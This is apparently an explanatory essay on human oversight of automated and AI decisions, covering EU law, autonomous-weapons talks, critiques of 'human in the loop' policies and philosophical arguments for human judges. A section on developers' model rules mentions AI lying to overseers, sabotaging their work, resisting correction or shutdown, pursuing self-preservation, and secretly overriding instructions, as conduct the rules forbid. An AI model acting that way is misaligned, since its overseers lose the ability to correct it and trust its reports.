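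The dispute affects how hard choices should be handled. If they are due to ignorance, the best response is to gather more information, and a machine that knows more than the person should perhaps decide. If they are due to vagueness, a coin toss or an agreed definition may be enough. Only Chang's account implies that the choice requires a commitment that a machine cannot make. She points out that the mathematics of her framework could be useful even if she is wrong about parity, since a machine could still report that it cannot rank two options. But she concedes that her account of committing and drifting would then be much harder to justify.

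### From proposal to prototype

Nobody has yet published evidence that the Parity Framework works. In April 2025, Chang reported that the philosopher Kit Fine was developing the mathematics, which represents approximate differences in value between options instead of giving each option its own value. Two engineers were building a version based on explicit rules, and a researcher at Google DeepMind was building one based on a language model, with a grant from the UK's AI Safety Institute. In her paper, she gave no test results and called the difficulties of building the model "legion". Wang's alternative is also untested. In February 2026, Chang told Cherwell that AI still needed her redesign and that it would be expensive.

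A useful test would check whether such a machine can distinguish cases that people find hard even when they have all the facts from cases where they are only uncertain or indifferent. Researchers would first have to show that people can make this distinction themselves. Measuring only how often the machine asks for help would not be enough.

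## Human oversight in ethics frameworks and law, and the case against relying on it

Philosophers have not settled what machines lack, but legislators and companies have already written rules that require a person to be involved in automated processes, usually under the heading of human oversight. The rules vary because some legislators and companies wanted the person to catch mistakes, while others wanted someone to answer to the people affected. Many critics share these aims but doubt that the person can achieve them.

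### Early principles

In 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which made human agency and oversight the first of seven requirements. The guidelines, which had no legal force, let designers choose between a human in the loop, on the loop or in command, but called for more testing and stricter governance the less oversight people could exercise over a system. This approach treats oversight and testing as partial substitutes, which makes sense if the person is there to catch errors, but less sense if a patient is owed a human decision, since testing can't provide one.

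UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted by its member states in 2021, relies more on standing. It accepts that people may hand control to a machine in limited settings because it works better, but says a person or an organisation must remain responsible at every stage. Oversight can come from the public as well as from an individual supervisor, so a minister who answers to parliament for an algorithm might meet this standard even if no official checks individual results. The Recommendation is stricter about life-and-death decisions. It says that as a rule people should not cede these to machines, and it does not make that rule depend on how accurate the machines are.

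### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, addresses a similar concern in Article 22, which gives people an enforceable right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but it must let them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law can also authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

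Article 22 entitles a loan applicant to have a person hear her and reconsider the decision, even if the software is more accurate than any bank clerk. This right is therefore easier to explain by standing than by ability.

The word "solely" may let a company take a decision outside the article by having a clerk sign it. Wilson and colleagues think the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside the article. European data protection authorities tried to prevent such avoidance in guidance they endorsed in 2018. They said that a company could not escape the rule with a token human review, and that the reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision.

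A German case raised the opposite problem, in which a company claimed that its software had decided nothing. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, one applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one if it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

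After this ruling, the legal status of a score depends on what people do with it. Suppose two banks buy the same scores. Clerks at one refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while clerks at the other make their own enquiries and refuse 55. The score is probably a decision at the first bank and may not be at the second. The court did not say how much deference makes a score a decision, and rates of agreement are an imperfect guide to deference, since the clerks at the first bank might have examined every file and found that the score was usually right.

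### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about the overseer. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for ranking job applicants and for assessing who qualifies for public benefits. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that, as far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
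- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt

Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Australia's home-care algorithm would not meet this requirement, because an assessor who spots a mistaken result has no power to change it. The clinician who reviews a refused knee operation for Medicare has that power.

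Article 14 relies mainly on the assumption that human overseers can notice when something is wrong. Unless they can, they cannot serve its stated purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article lists what overseers must be in a position to do but sets no minimum success rate. A supplier can tell them about automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it.

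The Act's special rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects, has the same weakness. In most cases nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. If both make mistakes because they trust the software, they will tend to make them about the same faces. The figure could then be close to 20 per cent, and the second person would catch few of the first person's mistakes.

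These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that companies have a deadline but nobody has told them how to comply or who exactly the overseer is. Until the duties apply, there can be little evidence about how well they work.

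### Human judgement in war

Military rules can require human judgement without requiring a person to approve each attack. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator, though many of them need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. For example, a captain who switches on a ship's missile defences has judged where, when and against what they may fire, even if nobody approves each interception.

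This arrangement assumes that commanders can foresee roughly what a weapon will do and that they will answer for using it. Both assumptions weaken the longer the weapon operates and the more its surroundings change. The word "appropriate" lets the military decide how much weakening is acceptable.

At United Nations talks in Geneva, governments have had similar trouble agreeing on what human judgement means. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years' work, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. It counts a system as a lethal autonomous weapon if it can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari examines this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous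 Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

The same report also requires human judgement and control, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) explains. The two provisions are compatible if people exercise their judgement before the attack, for example by limiting the area in which the weapon may search. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could also be read this way.

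Governments that accepted the report disagree about what it commits them to. Russia's delegate told a meeting that September that human control is important for complying with the laws of war, but that each state should choose its form, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey's delegate said that the references to human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, or whether weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Removing the reference to predictability matters most for a rule that lets people judge in advance, because a commander can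 hardly judge an attack that she cannot foresee. However, the group's chairman told the September meeting that the report requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which restores part of what the experts removed.

Sari identifies another gap. The definition depends on what a combination of components can do, so a sensor that feeds data to many weapons might become part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could contribute to an attack. In a network, the component that spots a target and the one that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. International law requires many states to review new weapons before using them, but reviewers will struggle to examine a system if nobody knows beforehand what it will consist of.

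The participants also have different reasons for wanting a person involved. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says that machines cannot read signals in context as a person can, and so may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Better recognition software would weaken this argument. It would not affect the objection of António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who calls letting machines kill autonomously a moral red line. On the other side, Russia's delegate also appealed to what machines can do, claiming that autonomous weapons could cause less of the harm that the laws of war exist to prevent.

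The treaty's review conference in November 2026 did not resolve these differences. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. WGCU reported beforehand that the United States, Russia and Israel were set to oppose binding rules.

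### Models that judge under supervision

AI developers have written rules that ask their models to use judgement but also restrict it. Anthropic says in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. Socrates made much the same point with the example of the borrowed weapon. But Anthropic also keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties.

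Anthropic nevertheless asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, even if its broader ethical judgement favours doing so. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or try to avoid correction or shutdown. The company's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. Even if Claude were right to resist correction in some case, people might not have the evidence to tell that it was right.

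This argument depends on how well people can check a model's values, so it should weaken as methods for doing so improve, which makes it less permanent than UNESCO's claim about responsibility. It does not require machines to lack understanding or a stake in the result, so someone who thinks machines can judge well may find it easier to accept than UNESCO's claim.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, relies more on authority. It ranks instructions in a chain of command: OpenAI's come first, then those of developers who build on its models, then users'. A model must use judgement to work out what people mean, including what they left unsaid. But under versions from 2025, it should not adopt goals of its own, such as preserving itself, or appoint itself an enforcer of morality. When it acts on someone's behalf, it should stay within the scope they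 have agreed.

Suppose a model that checks requests for knee operations detects that its instructions lead it to refuse patients who live far from a physiotherapist. Under either company's document, it could raise the problem with the people in charge, but it should not secretly approve the operations. This protects the patients only if the objection reaches someone who acts on it.

### Policies that assume too much

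Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that overseers can do what governments ask of them. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 does. Others required that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or that their involvement be "meaningful", which usually meant that they could understand the system and override it.

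All these policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green found that the evidence was mostly against this. In experiments, people often followed bad recommendations, and when they overrode an algorithm they often made the result worse. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help. A policy can therefore give officials the discretion it requires without protecting anyone.

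Green's more serious charge is that these policies do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms" in government (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). Suppose an agency wants to buy software that would wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 applicants. The minister thinks that is too many, and approves the purchase only because officials will review the refusals and he assumes they will catch half the mistakes. If they catch only 10, the agency will still wrongly refuse 90 people, which is more than the minister would have accepted.

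Australia's cancelled unemployment payments fit this pattern. The law required officials to consider each person's circumstances, so anyone who read only the law would have thought that claimants had a safeguard.

This criticism is weaker where a government would have used the software anyway. Officials who catch 10 of every 100 mistakes then help 10 people, and removing those officials would help nobody. Green's evidence is strongest against approving a system on the promise of human oversight, but it does not show that an agency already committed to a system should dismiss its reviewers.

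### Unclear roles

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price trace the trouble to a mistaken view of how people and machines work together. Policymakers who see a weakness in an algorithm often add a person to supply the missing strength. The professors call this the MABA-MABA trap, after the lists engineers have long made of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A person working with a machine behaves differently from a person working alone, so the combination can have faults that neither has alone.

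Policymakers also rarely say what the person is for. Crootof and her colleagues identify nine roles:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, including biased or unsuitable results |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame |
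| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has acted |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a person |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

Medicare's reviewing clinician could fill several of these roles, but they call for different working conditions. To correct errors, she needs to know where the software tends to fail and to be told when her own decisions turn out to be wrong. To give reasons, she needs to understand the patient's file and write clearly. To slow down refusals, she only has to take her time, which her employer may count as a fault if it thinks her job is to correct errors cheaply. A regulator cannot tell whether she is doing her job well without first deciding which of these roles she is meant to fill.

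The list also limits Green's criticism. Most of the evidence he relies on concerns how well people correct machines, so it weakens the case for Article 14 more than the case for Article 22. A bank clerk who is poor at spotting the software's mistakes may still be able to listen to an applicant and explain why the bank refused her. If the law entitles her to an explanation, that explanation is valuable to her. But a government that wants oversight for this reason should not also claim that oversight makes the software safe.

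### Who takes the blame

An overseer who cannot prevent a failure may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

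One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots misunderstood what was happening and stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. She points out that automation had also given them few chances to practise flying by hand, and then returned control to them in an emergency.

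The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 raises the same issue. A self-driving test car operated by Uber hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The investigators criticised her inattention, but also Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

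The driver did do something wrong, and she was not only a victim of automation. The case is still troubling because Uber had hired her to watch for hours a car that rarely needed her, a task that people are known to do badly, and only she faced criminal charges. Philosophers who write about the responsibility gap worry that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm, whereas Elish worries that someone will be held responsible for more of it than they controlled.

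Her argument is awkward for lawmakers who want to strengthen oversight by giving overseers more authority. If a clinician has the formal power to overturn any refusal, she looks responsible for every mistaken refusal she signs. That would be fair if she had an hour for each file and access to the surgeon, but much less fair if her employer gave her ninety seconds.

### Humanwashing

Greenwashing means exaggerating how well a company treats the environment. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" in a similar sense, for writers and companies that mention a human in the loop to make a system look safe. They trace part of the problem to the word "loop", which has two meanings. In everyday use, someone kept in the loop receives information and usually does not have to act. In engineering, a control loop runs from sensors to a controller and back to the machinery, and a person in it can change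 what the machinery does. A company can therefore say a human is in the loop when that person only receives information, and let customers assume the person can change what the system does.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that deployed decision systems contain no loop, because information comes in from many places and the result does not normally return to them. This is too sweeping, since information sometimes does go back and forth. If Medicare's contractor refuses a surgeon's request, for example, the surgeon can add evidence and resubmit it. But a system may give its reviewer no way to learn what happened to the patient afterwards, which leaves her without the feedback she needs to improve. It is therefore more useful to ask where information returns than whether the system counts as a "loop".

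The law can encourage humanwashing. Wilson and colleagues say that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a human in the loop without saying what that person did. The AI Act contains a similar but narrower exception. Some software in sensitive fields is not classed as high-risk if it only does preparatory work for a human assessment and does not profile people. A supplier therefore gains by describing its product as preparatory, even if the officials who use it nearly always accept its output.

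Wilson and colleagues suggest questions for anyone who comes across the phrase. Does the human help to train the system, or take part in its decisions? If she takes part in decisions, what effect is she supposed to have, and what evidence is there that she has it? A company that cannot provide such evidence may still have an effective reviewer, but customers have no reason to assume so.

### Review before deployment

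Green proposes moving the main burden of oversight from individuals to institutions, rather than letting algorithms decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that any planned oversight would work. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

In the earlier example, the minister would have to see the results of a trial before approving the software. If officials in the trial caught 10 of every 100 mistakes, he could reject the system, demand a better one or change how the officials worked. Institutional review also places more responsibility on the people who chose the software, which makes it harder to put all the blame on an official at the end of the process.

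Institutional review also has limits. Software changes after approval, and so do the habits of the people who use it, so the results of a trial from two years ago may no longer apply. A legislature cannot study every algorithm that a government buys, and an agency that wants a system will be tempted to test it on easy cases. Nor does institutional review help a patient whose circumstances nobody foresaw. She needs someone who can look at her file now, even if that person is not good at finding the software's errors in general.

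### Oversight as a relation among people

Another reply to the critics is that they have studied the overseer in isolation. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who find that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law arises from interactions with others. If that is true, a training course cannot permanently equip an official to oversee software.

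Suppose one of Medicare's reviewers notices a patient who "declined" physiotherapy because the nearest clinic was three hours away. Working alone, she can correct one refusal. If she mentions it at lunch, her colleagues may remember similar files, and together they can ask the developers to record how far each patient lives from a clinic. The developers could not have found this problem by reading the code, and no single reviewer would have seen the pattern.

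Banks fears that AI will reduce such conversations. A precise-looking risk score or a fluent answer can make asking a colleague seem unnecessary. She cites a study that found that leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and that users preferred the models that did so. Professionals who get used to agreement might become less willing to hear criticism. This is plausible, but the study does not show this happening among doctors or judges who oversee AI at work.

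Relationships can also make oversight worse. Colleagues may teach a new reviewer that nobody on the team overrides the software, and she will learn this faster than anything in the manual. Banks recognises that good working relationships involve conflict. A manager who wants such relationships has to protect people who disagree as well as give them opportunities to talk.

### The power to refuse

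Critics and defenders of oversight can agree that a reviewer who cannot reject a result is not overseeing anything. Article 14 therefore requires that reviewers be able to override results, and the Australian Ombudsman asked for officials to have a similar power over home-care funding. McClune argues that the formal power is not enough, because organisations tend to penalise people who use it. Overriding a result takes time and delays an outcome everyone else wanted, whereas nobody notices when a reviewer approves it.

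Medicare's trial gives its reviewers the power to override the software, but its contractors profit from refusals and so have a reason to discourage overrides. They risk losing that profit on appeal, but this offsets the incentive only if enough patients appeal. A hospital or agency that wanted overseers to use their power could measure their work by how often later reviews upheld their decisions, and have someone outside the chain of command hear complaints about pressure. It could also check whether anyone had the authority to stop using the software, since overriding a recurring error case by case doesn't prevent it from happening again.

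Meehl's work on formulas suggests that people who freely override an accurate system will often make its decisions worse. The case for giving reviewers a real power to refuse is strongest where they have information that the system lacks, or where a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval. Without that power, a reviewer also cannot fairly be blamed for agreeing.

### Tens of thousands of agents

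All these replies become harder to apply when one company runs tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps and choose most of the steps themselves. If it ran 30,000 at once and each needed approval every ten minutes, its reviewers would receive 180,000 requests an hour. Spending a minute on each would take 3,000 people working without a break. Thirty reviewers would each have 0.6 seconds per request.

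People faced with this workload may turn to machines for help. McClune cites a September 2026 report that several contractors paid by OpenAI to grade its models' answers had lost their jobs for using AI to do it. A company could instead let the agents proceed and have its 30 reviewers check one step in a hundred. If one step in 10,000 were harmful, the agents would take 18 harmful steps an hour, and the reviewers would examine one of them every five or six hours. This sample can show how often the agents go wrong, but it would protect almost none of the people harmed. Checking a sample is a form of institutional oversight, even if the company calls it a human in the loop.

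Agents also change what reaches the reviewer. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, examines agents built on language models that could combine battlefield data for commanders. A commander might ask which of several trucks holds a hostage. The agent would choose which sensors to consult, find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and report how likely each truck was to hold the hostage. If a drone showed four vehicles and a patrol had reported a small convoy, the agent would also decide whether the difference mattered. The agent would therefore have settled much of how the situation was described before the commander decided whether to attack.

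Davidovic concludes that such agents are incompatible with the human judgement that the Geneva experts call for, at least in the parts of the process where the agents operate. She concedes that it is unclear how much progress armies have made with them, but the US Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026 includes agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. She considers a ban unrealistic.

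Commanders have always relied on other people to filter information, and those people exercise judgement of their own. When an intelligence officer decides that a discrepancy does not matter, her commander can ask what she left out, and a court can ask her later. No rule had to list her work as oversight, because a person was certain to do it. When an AI agent takes over that work, a rule that protects only the final approval will keep the commander in place, but not several of the people whose judgement the commander used to rely on.

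## Whether it matters that a person decides

Most of the evidence against human oversight shows that people are bad at catching a machine's errors. But someone could be owed a human decision even if the machine were more accurate. Writers who think so usually appeal to responsibility, to the reasons behind a decision, to the idea that judges should be open to judgement themselves, or to people's ability to follow and contest the procedures that govern them.

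A plan for unemployment benefits in Nevada is a good test of these arguments. Software would read the transcript and documents from a claimant's hearing and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). Nobody can read the transcript of a long hearing in five minutes, so a busy referee might well sign only because the software recommended it. Suppose the software is nevertheless right more often than she was when she had three hours. If the claimant has still lost something by not having a person decide, it is unclear whether the referee's signature restores it.

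### Who answers for the machine

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines disrupt the usual way of assigning blame. If a lift falls because its cable was badly made, the manufacturer is responsible, and if it falls because it was overloaded, the operator is responsible, since each could have prevented the accident. But a machine that keeps learning after it is sold may behave in ways that neither could predict or control. Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm the machines cause.

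Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers warned the army that it might make mistakes, and it has learned a lot since they handed it over. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose its target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

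Critics reply that designers and commanders can be held responsible for things they did not foresee. People would blame someone who let a tiger loose in a park precisely because she could not predict whom it would bite. They would have the same reason to blame a commander who releases a weapon without knowing how it will behave around prisoners. If she knows from tests that it fires on surrendering soldiers once in 10,000 encounters, she chose to run that risk, and a court can ask her to defend her choice. If everyone took proper care and harm came anyway, nobody is to blame, but the same is true when a careful surgeon loses a patient.

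This reply closes most of the gap, but the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas thinks it leaves something out. In a 2023 lecture, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that people remain responsible for designing and deploying an AI judge, but calls their responsibility "distal and diffuse", unlike the direct responsibility a human judge can take for a particular case. Suppose a minister approves software knowing that it will wrongly refuse about 40 of every 1,000 sound claims, and Mrs Lee's is one of them. The minister can explain why she accepted that error rate, but not why the software refused Mrs Lee's claim. An appeal and a minister who pays compensation may be enough if Mrs Lee wants her money, but not if she wants an account of her own case from whoever decided it.

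A signature identifies who approved the decision, and the law may hold the signer liable. But blaming her is fair only if she knew enough about the case and had some control over the result. Otherwise, she is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel as software takes over more of their choice. They had 274 people, recruited online, watch ten videos from a delivery drone that kept running into emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. After each emergency, the screen listed six actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the participant's group, software greyed out zero, two, four or five of the actions, always leaving the correct one available except in the last emergency,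 when every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

People left with a single action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups. People with a single action also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the outcome. They could reject the action but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions, probably because rejecting it would not have saved the drone. They were faster and more accurate than everyone else. Cutting the options from six to two did not improve accuracy, so the drone became safer only when people had no choice between actions.

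The people who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible in turn. Faas and colleagues state in their summary that ratings of the AI did not change either, although their detailed results show a difference between the group with one option and the group with six. A company could therefore keep a person in the loop and end up with an overseer who feels little responsibility and does not hold the developer any more responsible.

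The experiment measured people's feelings, though, which can be mistaken. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, however many buttons they had. People with more options may have felt worse because of crashes they had caused earlier, or they may have blamed themselves for a crash they could not prevent. The opposite mistake is more worrying in Nevada. A referee who signs a ruling without reading it may feel hardly responsible for it, even though she could have changed it and chose not to check it.

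### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One is the familiar claim that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules. The other is that even if a machine made the same choices as a good soldier, or better ones, it could not make them for the right reasons. They compare the machine to a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but obeys every law of war. Sending him seems wrong even if he kills only the people a decent soldier would have killed.

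A less violent example makes it easier to see who is wronged. Suppose two Nevada referees would each approve the same claim, one because the claimant's employer dismissed her unfairly and the other because he likes her accent. She gets the same money on the same day either way. The second referee deserves criticism, and claimants with other accents have reason to fear him. But even if he would, by coincidence, decide every case correctly, the claimant might still object that he treated the merits of her case as irrelevant, which is a kind of contempt.

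Software has no contempt for anyone. A guide dog stops at the kerb without caring about traffic law, and its owner does not mind. The example of the racist soldier shows that it is bad to act on the wrong reasons, but it does not follow that it is bad to use something that has no reasons of its own. The people who deploy software can have good reasons, such as paying more of the valid claims.

Purves and colleagues could answer that killing is different from stopping at a kerb, because we owe it to a person to consider whether there is reason to kill him in particular. They need some such distinction because they hope their objections do not also apply to civilian machines. But a gunner who shells a position several miles away does not consider each person there either. If shelling like this is sometimes permissible, then an attack can be permissible even when nobody has considered each person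 it might kill.

Jenkins and Purves (2016, *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*) find it plausible that robots will lack mental capacities, such as empathy, that people need for moral decisions. As with understanding, a lack of empathy counts against an accurate machine only if a decision made without it is worse in itself.

Tasioulas's version is easier to defend, because it concerns the grounds of a decision rather than the machine's motives. He describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. That flaw would show up as ordinary inaccuracy when the classifier was given photos of huskies in snow. His stronger example is Lex Machina, a system that predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do. It uses data from over 100,000 past cases, including the names of the judges and law firms. Suppose it correctly predicts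 that an inventor will lose because her lawyers usually do. A court could not give this as its reason for ruling against her. She is owed a ground that justifies the result, whether a judge or a machine decides her case.

The kind of evidence matters too. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith about a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend walks past and sees that the screen is blue, while the owner, who is out, infers that it probably is. Both may be right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been red. Similarly, if a court fined a driver because nine in ten drivers on her road break the speed limit, she would be fined however she drove, so the fine would give nobody a reason to slow down.

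Huq, a law professor at Chicago, thinks this loss of deterrence is a problem for the state and gives the driver no grounds for complaint. That seems too quick, since a careful driver can object that she could have done nothing to avoid the fine. But he is right that human officials also rely on statistical evidence, and that governments mostly use machine learning to predict what people will do, not to establish what they did. The driver's objection is to fining people on statistical evidence, whether a person or a machine decides.

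A referee who signs because the software is usually right may have a good reason, but it concerns the software and not how the claimant lost her job. The referee's signature adds no justification for the result beyond any that the recommendation already gives.

### Judged by someone who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge should themselves be exposed to judgement. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day stand trial herself. That gives her reason to think "there but for the grace of God", and it makes the verdict part of how citizens govern themselves. A machine will never stand trial, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. They intend the argument to hold even if machines come to judge better than people by every measure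 of results.

Many human judges do not meet this standard. A clinician who reviews knee operations for Medicare will probably be a Medicare patient one day, but an immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported. Few people would close the immigration courts for that reason. A defender of the standard could say that the judge only has to imagine being deported. In that case her imagination is what matters, and her exposure to the law is just one thing that might prompt it.

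Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end could be restraint, since a judge has less reason to be cruel if she may face the same treatment. The officials who write an AI judge's instructions might have a taste for cruelty even though the machine has none. On this view, it would matter more that those officials are subject to their own rules than that each verdict comes from somebody who could stand trial.

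Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility also makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Tasioulas offers a possible explanation. A merciful judge has reasons, such as a thief's repentance or his abusive childhood, and engineers could train a machine to respond to the same facts. If the thief deserves four years and receives two, he goes home on the same day whether the judge or the machine sentenced him. But only the judge's sentence expresses sympathy from someone who shares the human condition.

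Tasioulas finds a similar value in being held to account by a fellow human. Punishing someone treats him as responsible for what he did, and Tasioulas thinks the fullest respect may require a judge who can take responsibility too. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even if that judge might make more errors. Dhami herself would prefer an algorithm. If people differ this much about the value of a human judge, that is some reason to let each defendant decide whether to give one up.

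Many real judges are hurried or harsh. Tasioulas replies that it at least makes sense to hope for answerability and solidarity from a human judge, but not from a machine. He also accepts that a human process can lose some or all of its value if its decisions are systematically wrong, so he does not claim that this value always outweighs accuracy. A defendant might reasonably prefer a lower chance of wrongful conviction to the hope of sympathy.

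Nevada's referee could lose her own job and claim benefits, so her signature meets the minimum requirement that a judge be someone who could also be judged. But she shows the claimant no mercy or solidarity by signing unless she thinks about him long enough to imagine changing places with him.

### Rule by algorithm

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is about whether governments may use algorithms to make public decisions. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms structure and constrain the decisions that affect people. He builds on an older objection to rule by experts, which is that even if experts would make better laws, other citizens could reasonably refuse to obey them because they cannot check the experts' claim to know better. Danaher thinks public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can understand and take part in the procedures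 that produce them. Opaque algorithms can prevent both, even when they improve the results.

This argument does not always favour people over machines. If Australia published the points its home-care formula gave for each answer, an older person could add up her own score and find any mistake. An official who told her only that her needs were "not severe enough" would give her much less to argue with. Huq also points out that human minds are opaque, so transparency does not neatly separate human decisions from machine ones. People and machines still differ in scale. When a single model handles every claim, citizens cannot compare its decisions with a colleague's, as they could with an official's.

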